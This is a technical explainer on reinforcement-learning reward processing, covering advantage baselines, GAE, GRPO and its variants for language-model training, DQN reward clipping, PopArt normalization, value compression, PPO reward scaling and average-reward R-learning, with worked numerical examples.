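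A single number is a poor baseline for a learner that faces both good and bad situations. Suppose the fruit-picking robot works at two gates. The paths at one gate have returns of 4 and 6, and those at the other have returns of 49 and 51. If the baseline is the average return, 27.5, both paths at the poor gate get signals below −20 and both at the rich gate get signals above +20. These signals mostly measure which gate the robot was at, which it did not choose. Subtracting each gate's own value, 5 or 50, instead gives −1 and +1 at both gates. If the neutral point of human feeling is a built-in baseline, as some people speculate, it would have the same weakness as the single number.

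This is why many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the value of each state and use that prediction as the baseline. If the prediction is exact, the average signal after an action is that action's advantage.

The learner still needs an estimate of the return. It can wait until the end of the run and add up the actual rewards, or it can take one reward and let the critic predict the rest, which gives the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$. *Generalized advantage estimation*, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, combines the two. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, give the formula as

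$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later errors receive. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first error is used. With $\lambda = 1$, each later prediction appears twice with opposite signs and cancels out, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$.

Suppose the robot takes the path to the rich orchard, an action whose true advantage is +1. The robot correctly predicts a value of 5 for the gate but wrongly predicts 6 for the orchard, which is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first error is 1 + 0.5 × 6 − 5 = −1 and the next is 10 − 6 = 4.

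| $\lambda$ | Estimated advantage of going right |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0 |
| 0.95 | −1 + 0.475 × 4 = 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the wrong prediction makes a good choice look bad. The baseline proof does not apply, because the prediction for the orchard depends on which path the robot took. With $\lambda = 1$, only the prediction for the gate remains. It is a true baseline, so it does not bias the average update even if it is wrong.

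The drawback of $\lambda = 1$ is noise. If picking fruit in the rich orchard gave either 0 or 20 with equal probability, the estimate would be −4 on some trips and +6 on others. With $\lambda = 0$ and an accurate critic, it would be +1 every time. Engineers therefore often choose a value slightly below 1, such as the 0.95 common in PPO.

### Group baselines for language models

A critic is less attractive when the policy is a large language model. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard design uses a critic as large as the policy, which takes a lot of compute to train. Its predictions are also often inaccurate, because responses are long and the reward usually comes only at the end.

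A cheaper way to estimate how well a model usually does on a question is to let it answer several times. In *leave-one-out* REINFORCE, or RLOO, the model writes $G$ answers to the same question, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The model samples the answers independently, so the average of the others does not depend on answer $i$, and the baseline proof applies.

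Subtracting the average of all $G$ rewards looks less safe, because that average includes the answer's own reward. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the result differs from the leave-one-out signal only by a constant factor:

$$R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

With eight answers the factor is 7/8, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

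*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the group. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its signal is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives this same number, and the algorithm uses it in place of the critic's advantage estimate in PPO.

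Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets two answers right. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8 \approx 0.433$. A correct answer therefore has a GRPO signal of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one has a signal of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight signals add up to zero. The table gives the signals for other numbers of correct answers.

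| Correct out of 8 | Leave-one-out: correct, wrong | Mean subtracted: correct, wrong | GRPO: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, 0 | none, 0 | none, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.14 | 0.88, −0.13 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.86, −0.29 | 0.75, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.57, −0.57 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 |
| 7 | 0.14, −1 | 0.13, −0.88 | 0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 | 0, none | 0, none | 0, none |

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every signal is zero. (GRPO would have to divide zero by zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) Total failure and complete success have the same effect because the group baseline removes the level of reward. A critic would produce different signals in the two cases. If it had predicted 0.25 for the question, eight wrong answers would each have a signal of about −0.25.

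Critics may return to language-model training. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each and averaged the critics' predictions. Two small critics that start from the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes, so they trained each critic on a different share of the answers to every question. The method scored about 3% higher than ordinary PPO and used 20% less peak memory.

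### Dividing by the standard deviation

The baseline proof covers GRPO's subtraction of the mean reward but not its division by the standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that this division gives each question a weight that depends on the sampled answers, so the average update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective.

Zichen Liu and colleagues raised this objection in 2025. They argued that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias related to difficulty. When nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies the signal. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out this division and also removes an adjustment for the length of each answer.

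Bay and Yearick give the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Without the division, training raises the average of $p$ over all questions. With it, and with large groups, training instead raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result they credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of this function is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$. An extra percentage point of accuracy on a very hard or very easy question therefore counts 2.3 times as much as one on a question that the model gets right half the time.

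Groups with mixed results still have the most influence. For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick prove that the update for a question is the difference between the average gradients of its correct and wrong answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards in GRPO and by their variance in Dr. GRPO. A group with one correct answer out of eight therefore has 66% of the effect of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO, if the difference between the average gradients is the same in both groups.

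Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on what the designer wants. In a simulation with 6,000 questions, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised accuracy on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Each simulated question had its own adjustable success rate, so the result shows how the formulas behave but not what happens when one language model learns many questions together. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares the methods on a real model with a billion parameters. After 80 training steps on grade-school mathematics, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6%. The difference was no larger than the variation between runs, though 80 steps may be too few for a larger one to appear.

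Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how far apart good and bad answers scored. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training a language model that can use search tools, gives this as the reason for dropping the division in its search training. In a group of 16, a single success receives a signal of +3.75 whether it beat the other answers by 1 point or by 0.1. If the small gap is a grading error, the model learns from it as strongly as from a real success.

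A small penalty can have the same effect. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and one of them loses another 0.01 for being too long. After division by the standard deviation, the long answer has a signal of about −2.65 and the other seven have +0.38, the same signals as if those seven had been correct. With only the mean subtracted, the signals would be about −0.009 and +0.001.

Some methods instead divide by the standard deviation of the rewards across a whole batch of questions. This still cancels the overall scale of the rewards, but it does not give some questions more weight than others.

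### Groups whose answers all score the same

Groups with identical scores are common. If a model has a chance $p$ of answering correctly, the probability that $G$ answers are all right or all wrong is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For eight answers, this probability is less than 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would have no signal. Larger groups help but require generating more answers, and with 16 answers the probability at $p = 0.05$ is still 44%.

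DAPO, a 2025 modification of GRPO, discards these groups and samples other questions until the batch is full. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this *dynamic sampling* among DAPO's changes, along with removing the KL penalty. Dynamic sampling keeps each batch full of useful comparisons, but it does not help the model learn from a question it never answers correctly. The discarded answers also take as much computation to generate as the others.

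Very small groups have a different problem, because the mean of two or four rewards is a noisy estimate of the model's usual reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a variant for such groups that subtracts the median instead of the mean.

### What developers use in 2026

In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) examined seven open-source programs for training language models with reinforcement learning. All seven offered GRPO as of mid-October 2026.

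| Method | Programs that offer it, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 6 |
| Dynamic sampling | 6 |
| PPO with generalized advantage estimation | 6 |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 5 |
| Baselines based on the minimum-variance formula | 1 |

Pan warns that these numbers, which show what is available, do not measure how often people use it. Pan also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Two mention dynamic sampling, a third describes a variant of it, and one mentions Dr. GRPO.

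*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a model NVIDIA released in June 2026, describes training with a version of GRPO that uses 16 answers per question. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also names GRPO, but its formula subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Rufus-Air*, from September 2026, does the same in its search training. Readers can therefore no longer tell from the name GRPO whether a developer rescales reward differences or only subtracts the mean.

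Kimi K2, another large Chinese model, is trained with a squared-error loss instead of the usual policy gradient. According to *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026), its training still uses a group baseline similar to the leave-one-out baseline. Group baselines are thus standard in openly documented training, while dividing by the standard deviation is optional. The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about their methods.

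### Why some advantages must be negative

The advantages at the robot's gate, −1 and +1, average zero. The same holds in every state, because a state's value is the average value of the actions the policy takes there:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s) = 0$$

So unless the policy's actions are all equally good, some advantages are negative even when every reward is positive. If a policy picks each of two actions half the time and their rewards are 101 and 100, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0.

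As a policy improves, negative advantages become rarer and larger. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy takes the better one with probability $p$. At $p = 0.9$, the better action has an advantage of +0.1 and the worse one −0.9. At $p = 0.99$, the advantages are +0.01 and −0.99. Once the policy always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, however high its reward.

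This property belongs to exact advantages, and the signals in a real algorithm can depart from it. If a critic's predictions are still too low, every signal may be positive for a while. GRPO and leave-one-out signals always add up to zero within a group, but other baselines need not have this effect. Ritter and colleagues, for example, use

$$\hat{V} = \beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{R_i/\beta}\right)$$

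which lies between the group's mean and its highest reward, depending on the parameter $\beta$. For two correct answers out of eight and $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.86. The correct answers are then 0.14 above the baseline and the wrong ones 0.86 below it, so the average is well below zero. (Their algorithm adjusts the model's log-probabilities to match these differences instead of multiplying updates by them.)

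A designer can also choose a baseline that avoids negative signals. With rewards of 101 and 100, subtracting 100 gives signals of 1 and 0. The average update is still correct, and its variance at $p = 0.5$ is 0.0625, compared with about 2,525 without a baseline. At $p = 0.9$, this baseline gives a lower variance than the mean reward does. But the designer has to know roughly how bad the worst outcome is. If one rare action had a reward of 0, a baseline low enough to keep every signal non-negative would leave the signals for the two common actions at 101 and 100, and almost all of the original variance would remain.

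## Reward clipping and adaptive normalization

A baseline removes the level of reward and keeps the gaps between rewards. DQN, an agent that researchers at DeepMind described in 2015, did almost the reverse. It learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image, using a neural network that predicted the value of each possible action. (DQN is short for deep Q-network.) Its reward was the change in the game's score, which the program cut to the range from −1 to 1:

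$$\tilde r = \max(-1, \min(1, r))$$

Game scores are whole numbers, so clipping turned every gain into +1 and every loss into −1, regardless of size.

The designers wanted one program to learn many games with the same settings. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Updates grow with the size of the prediction errors, so a step size that suits Pong could be far too large for Ms. Pac-Man. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that clipping limits the size of the training targets, which makes it easier to find a step size that works across all the games.

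### How clipping changes the task

*Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists two other items in Ms. Pac-Man, a dot worth 10 points and a cherry worth 100. Suppose the player has time for only one of the following before the game ends.

| Choice | Points | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a ghost | 1,600 | 1 |
| Eat a cherry | 100 | 1 |
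| Eat two dots | 20 | 2 |

With clipped rewards, the best choice is the two dots, even though they are worth the fewest points. When every reward is zero or at least 1, a learner trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. Clipping also shrinks large losses, so a plan that gains 1 point twice and loses 100 points once has a clipped total of +1 and ranks above doing nothing. In Pong, where no reward is larger than 1 in magnitude, clipping changes nothing.

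DQN also clipped its temporal-difference errors to the same range. This limits how far a single error can move a prediction, but it can distort predictions when large outcomes are rare. Suppose an action leads one time in ten to a state worth 10 and otherwise to nothing, so its true value is 1. If the current prediction is $v$, the clipped error is $-v$ nine times in ten and +1 one time in ten. These average to zero when $0.9v = 0.1$, so the prediction settles near 0.11. The learner would then prefer an action that is reliably worth 0.5 over this one.

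### PopArt

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced *PopArt*, a method for handling rewards of very different sizes without changing the task. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". PopArt leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the targets that the value network learns to predict. For an agent like DQN, a target $Y$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.

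PopArt keeps a running mean of the targets, $\mu$, and a running mean of their squares, $\nu$. With a small rate $\beta$, each new target changes them as follows:

$$\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu' = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$$

The spread $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the targets. The network learns to predict $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$, which stays near zero whether the game's scores are in single digits or in thousands. Its last layer computes a normalized prediction $n = wh + b$, where $h$ is the output of the layers below, and the program converts this back to an ordinary value:

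$$v = \sigma n + \mu$$

This creates a problem. Whenever $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changes, $v$ changes for every state, including states that the new target had nothing to do with. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma w}{\sigma'}, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

If we substitute these into $\sigma'(w'h + b') + \mu'$, the new terms cancel and leave $\sigma(wh+b) + \mu$, the old prediction.

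As an example of one update, let $\mu = 20$, $\sigma = 5$ and $\beta = 0.2$ (a much higher rate than programs normally use), and let the last layer have $w = 1.2$ and $b = 0.4$. The learner is in a state with $h = 0.5$, so its normalized prediction is 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 1 and its value estimate is 5 × 1 + 20 = 25. It then observes a target of 30.

1. The mean rises to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22, and the spread rises to 6.
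2. The correction changes $w$ to 5 × 1.2/6 = 1 and $b$ to (5 × 0.4 + 20 − 22)/6 = 0.
3. The normalized prediction is now 0.5, and the value is 6 × 0.5 + 22 = 25, as before.
4. The normalized target is (30 − 22)/6 = 1.33, so the error is 1.33 − 0.5 = 0.83. With a step size of 0.1, training the last layer on this error raises the value from 25 to about 25.6.

Without the correction, the value of this state would have jumped from 25 to 28 before any learning took place. The value of another state, with $h = -1$, would have jumped from 16 to 17.2, although the learner had no new information about it.

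PopArt updates the statistics before it trains the network, which protects the network from sudden large targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalized target cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in magnitude, which is 2 for $\beta = 0.2$. If the target in the example had been 1,020 instead of 30, the spread would have risen to about 400 and the normalized target would have been just under 2.

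They tested the correction on a simple prediction problem. A small network learned to convert binary codes into numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to remain stable when the large number appeared, so the network learned the smaller numbers slowly. Normalization without the correction allowed a larger step size, but each large number made the predictions for the small ones less accurate. PopArt, which includes the correction, did much better than either.

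### Where the level goes

PopArt removes the level $\mu$ and the scale $\sigma$ from the network's targets but stores both. The algorithm uses them to recover the unnormalized values whenever it computes a new target. Since $\sigma$ is positive, normalization doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

Subtracting the mean does little. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that PopArt with plain gradient descent makes the same predictions as an unnormalized network that divides the updates to its lower layers by $\sigma^2$. The mean enters that second algorithm only through $\sigma$, which measures the spread around it. PopArt uses $\mu$ to store the level of the predictions, which an unnormalized network stores in its last layer.

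The division by $\sigma^2$ matters because, in an ordinary network, the update to the lower layers depends on the error multiplied by the weights above, and both grow with the targets. Doubling all the targets therefore doubles the updates to the last layer but quadruples those to the lower layers, an effect that PopArt removes.

Subtracting the mean from each *reward* is a reward shift, which can change the best policy when the learner can end the task. PopArt normalizes the returns instead. For the robot that receives −1 per step until it leaves a building, the short and long routes have returns of −2.71 and −6.51 with $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\mu = -5$ and $\sigma = 2$, the normalized returns are about +1.1 and −0.8, so the short route is still better.

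### Results on Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared clipping with PopArt on 57 Atari games. They used Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. With raw rewards and no normalization, the typical size of the gradient varied across games by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size could suit them all. With clipping it still varied by a factor of almost 10,000, and with PopArt by less than 100. (These ranges cover 95% of the games.)

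After 200 million frames of play per game, PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%, on a scale where a random player scores 0% and a human tester 100%. PopArt did about as well as clipping on a typical game, and large gains on some games raised the average.

The two agents often played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and dots alike, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent went straight for a valuable mothership, which took it to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that, with $\gamma = 0.99$, both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead, which was too short to account for the disadvantage of advancing quickly.

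*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a single network that played all 57 games. Without normalization, games with large or frequent rewards dominate its training. During training, the running mean rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling.

Their agent had a separate mean $\mu_i$, spread $\sigma_i$ and value output for each game $i$. It used the same statistics to rescale the learning signal for the policy:

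$$\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i = \frac{G - v_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The means cancel because the value $v_i$ is already a baseline, and subtracting it removes the overall level of the returns. Only the division by $\sigma_i$ is new. With this division, beating the prediction by 500 points in a game with a spread of 1,000 counts as much as beating it by 1 point in a game with a spread of 2. The policy did not receive the game's identity as an input and had to infer it from the screen.

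The table gives IMPALA's median score across the games, with and without PopArt, on the same human scale.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

With raw rewards, ordinary IMPALA learned nothing on at least half the games. Giving it a separate value output for each game did not help, so the improvement came from the normalization. Both PopArt agents passed the median human score, which Hessel and colleagues believed no single agent had done before on these games. Each trained on 11.4 billion frames, the same number that 57 separate DQN agents would use in total. That count excludes the 23 other copies that ran alongside each agent to tune its settings.

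Dividing by $\sigma_i$ changes only the size of the updates within one game, but across games it also changes the weight of each game, much as dividing by the group's standard deviation in GRPO changes the weight of each question. This could change which policy is best if the network is too small to play every game well.

### Why clipping is hard to beat

A later comparison was less favorable to PopArt. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy-gradient agent separately on each Atari game. Raw rewards gave very poor results, PopArt gave much better ones, and clipping gave the best. PopArt still did better than clipping on several games, such as Centipede, where the agent trained on clipped rewards got stuck with a poor strategy. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), which tests another way of adjusting the scale, also found that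 clipping gave a significantly higher mean score.

If clipping only solved the problem of scale, a method that solves it without distorting the task should do at least as well. The 2019 comparison therefore suggests that the distortion itself helps, because frequent scoring is a good goal in many Atari games. The relative sizes of the rewards may not be worth learning from. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), the programmer John Carmack calls some of these differences in size "bad information", such as the extra points for higher targets in Breakout and Space Invaders.

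A rule that works well on Atari may not work well on other tasks. The 2019 study also ran its agents, without further tuning, on 28 simulated control tasks. Every reward in those tasks lay between 0 and 1, so clipping had no effect. The agent with PopArt did much better than the one with clipping, but it also learned its own discount factor and how long to repeat each action, so the result does not show how much of the difference was due to PopArt.

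### Compressing large values

Another approach shrinks large values more than small ones. In 2018 Tobias Pohlen and colleagues proposed the function

$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Ignoring the last term, $h$ turns 10 into 2.3 and 1,600 into 39. A ghost is still worth more than a dot, but only 17 times as much instead of 160. The learner does not apply $h$ to each reward. It converts the predicted value of the next state back to ordinary units, adds the reward, and compresses the total:

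$$Y = h\left(r + \gamma\,h^{-1}(Q(s',a'))\right)$$

If nothing in the task is random, this compression preserves the ranking of actions, because $h$ always increases. Randomness can change the ranking, because the average of the compressed values differs from the compressed average. Suppose one action always returns 35 and another returns 0 or 99 with equal chance. The gamble is better on average, at 49.5. After compression, the safe action is worth $\sqrt{36} - 1 = 5$ and the gamble is worth 0 or 9, an average of 4.5, so the learner prefers the safe action.

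According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, this compression had become the main way to use unclipped Atari rewards by 2021. Agent57, the strongest Atari agent of the time, used it instead of PopArt.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a stronger compression:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\,\ln(|z|+1)$$

This turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,600 into 7.4. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined runs inside that model. In the version published in 2025, its value network avoids the problem with gambles by predicting probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns, spaced closely near zero and widely far from it. When a target falls between two entries, DreamerV3 splits the probability between them. If the neighboring entries are 20 and 50, a target of 29 becomes a 70% probability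 of 20 and a 30% probability of 50, which average 29. The network's predictions are therefore correct averages in ordinary units, while its training errors depend only on probabilities and stay small.

When DreamerV3 updates its policy, it divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, averaged over recent batches. If the returns are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, the divisor is 900. A single extreme return hardly changes these percentiles, although it could greatly increase a standard deviation. DreamerV3 also never divides by less than 1, so it does not magnify tiny differences.

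DreamerV3 performed well on a wide range of tasks using the same settings for each. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* added DreamerV3's methods to PPO but found no general improvement. Reward clipping, a simpler method, was again hard to beat.

### Reward scaling in PPO programs

Many PPO programs also rescale rewards, although the original PPO paper says little about it. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes how the standard code does this. The program keeps a rolling sum of past rewards, discounting the older ones, and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of the sums so far:

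$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \frac{r_t}{\mathrm{std}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}$$

Suppose the rewards so far are 2, 4 and 6 and $\gamma = 0.5$. The rolling sums are 2, 5 and 8.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.66, so the reward of 6 becomes 2.26.

The program divides by the spread of the sums because the value network has to predict sums of rewards, not single rewards. It does not subtract the mean, since that would shift the rewards. Division by a positive number keeps every sign and, once the divisor has settled, the best policy. (It does change the weight of rewards against any entropy or KL term, much like changing a temperature.)

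The code then clips the scaled rewards, usually to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10. This rarely matters when rewards are frequent, but it can when they are rare. Suppose a learner receives a reward only once in 10,000 steps on average, either 1 or 2 with equal chance, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The standard deviation of the rolling sums is then about 0.11, so the rewards become about 9 and 18. Clipping at 10 reduces the larger reward to 10, so it is now worth only slightly more than the smaller one.

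Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of reward scaling and three other implementation details on two simulated walking robots. PPO reached its highest scores only with reward scaling. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on three robot tasks.

PPO programs usually normalize the advantages as well. According to ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), the official code subtracts the mean advantage in each minibatch, a small part of the collected data, and divides by the standard deviation. This already cancels the scale of the policy's learning signal, so the gains from reward scaling probably come through the value network, which would otherwise have to learn large targets. *Revisiting Design Choices* offers a similar explanation: a new value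 network predicts small numbers, so large rewards outweigh its predictions in the advantage estimates.

Reward scaling may matter less for language models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO training went much the same with and without reward scaling.

Some language-model code uses a variant that looks similar but can change the task. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces an optional step that subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the mean back. For rewards of 2 and 10, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so they become 5 and 7. Plain division would give 0.5 and 2.5. The gap between the two rewards is 2 either way, but adding the mean back makes each reward 4.5 higher than plain division does. This can change which behavior earns the larger total. One reward of 10 is originally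 worth more than three rewards of 2, and plain division preserves that order, with totals of 2.5 and 1.5. Adding the mean back reverses it, with totals of 7 and 15.

### Variants from 2025

More recent methods keep their statistics for longer. *HEPPO-GAE* (2025), a version of PPO designed for specialized hardware, standardizes rewards with a running mean and standard deviation of all rewards since training began. The paper argues that standardizing each round of training separately hides progress. If a learner's average reward rises from 1 to 10 between two rounds, separate standardization turns both averages into 0. A running mean changes slowly enough to preserve some of the difference, but subtracting it still shifts the rewards.

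*DCPO* (2025) does something similar for language models, with a separate record for each question. Suppose a model gets two of eight answers right the first time it sees a question and all eight right the second time. The second group gives no signal on its own. Over both groups, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the second group's eight correct answers are 0.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the model can still learn from them.

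*DEBUGGING RL*, a guide to the widely used software library PyTorch, recommends keeping rewards between −1 and 1 or standardizing them with a running mean and standard deviation. Standardizing subtracts the mean, which conflicts with Schulman's advice to scale rewards without shifting them.

### Comparison of the methods

The table shows what each method does to the reward, value target or advantage it acts on. The last column assumes a single task, no entropy or KL term, and statistics that have settled.

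| Method | Removes level? | Removes size? | Keeps sign? | Can change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-value baseline | Yes | No | No | No |
| DQN reward clipping | No | Yes, above 1 | Yes | Yes |
| PopArt | Yes, but stores it | Overall scale, but stores it | No | No |
| Square-root compression of values | No | Partly, for large values | Yes | Yes, if outcomes are random |
| DreamerV3 percentile scaling | No | Overall scale, if the range is above 1 | Yes | No |
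| PPO reward scaling | No | Overall scale | Yes | No |
| PPO reward scaling, then clipping | No | Overall scale and extremes | Yes | Yes, if scaled rewards exceed the limit |
| Dividing the spread, then restoring the mean | No | Scale of the gaps | No | Yes, if the number of steps can vary |
| Standardizing every reward | Yes | Overall scale | No | Yes, if the number of steps can vary |

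## Average-reward learning and differential values

In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best. Average-reward methods subtract the learner's own average reward per step. A reward then counts as positive only if it is above that average.

### The average-reward criterion

The average reward of a policy $\pi$ is the reward per step that it earns in the long run:

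$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n]}{n}$$

In average-reward learning, the best policy is the one with the highest average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Sridhar Mahadevan, recommends this criterion for cyclical tasks, in which the learner keeps returning to the same situations.

Suppose a learner moves back and forth between two states, A and B. It receives a reward of 3 for each step from A to B and 1 for each step back, so its average reward is 2 per step. Subtracting the average gives *differential rewards* of +1 and −1. If the designer adds 100 to every reward, the average also rises by 100, to 102, so the differential rewards are still +1 and −1.

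The average alone cannot guide single decisions, because it is the same wherever the learner starts. As *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out, it carries no information about which states are better to be in. For that the learner needs the *differential return*, the sum of all later differential rewards without discounting:

$$G_t = (r_{t+1} - \bar r) + (r_{t+2} - \bar r) + (r_{t+3} - \bar r) + \dots$$

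Starting from A, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. The formal definition therefore takes the long-run average of the running totals, which is 0.5. Starting from B, the totals are −1, 0, −1, 0, and the average is −0.5. These are the *differential values* of the two states, and they satisfy the differential Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r - \bar r + v(s')\right]$$

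For A, the right side is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and for B it is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5. Values of 10.5 and 9.5 would also satisfy the equation, since it determines only the difference between the two states' values. But the average reward $\bar r$ must be 2, because adding the equations for A and B cancels the values and leaves $4 - 2\bar r = 0$.

### R-learning

Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, introduced an algorithm called R-learning that learns the average and the differential values together. It is modeled on Q-learning, which learns action values by moving each one toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. R-learning drops the discount and subtracts an estimate $\bar R$ of the average reward:

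$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r - \bar R + \max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

If the action was the one with the highest estimated value, the learner also updates the average:

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\left[r + \max_{a'}Q(s',a') - \max_{a'}Q(s,a') - \bar R\right]$$

It skips this update after exploratory actions, which would otherwise pull the estimate below the average of the policy it is trying to learn.

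A companion paper, Schwartz's *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (1993), describes two problems with discounting. In one example, an action gives an immediate reward of 1,000 but leads to a state labeled "Hell", while the alternative leads to "Heaven". If Heaven gives +1 per step forever and Hell gives −1, the discounted return is higher for the action that leads to Hell whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.998. A discount factor above that threshold causes what Schwartz calls *ramping*. When rewards are positive on average, all the values must rise far above zero, and they rise at different speeds. Until they converge, their errors can hide the differences between actions.

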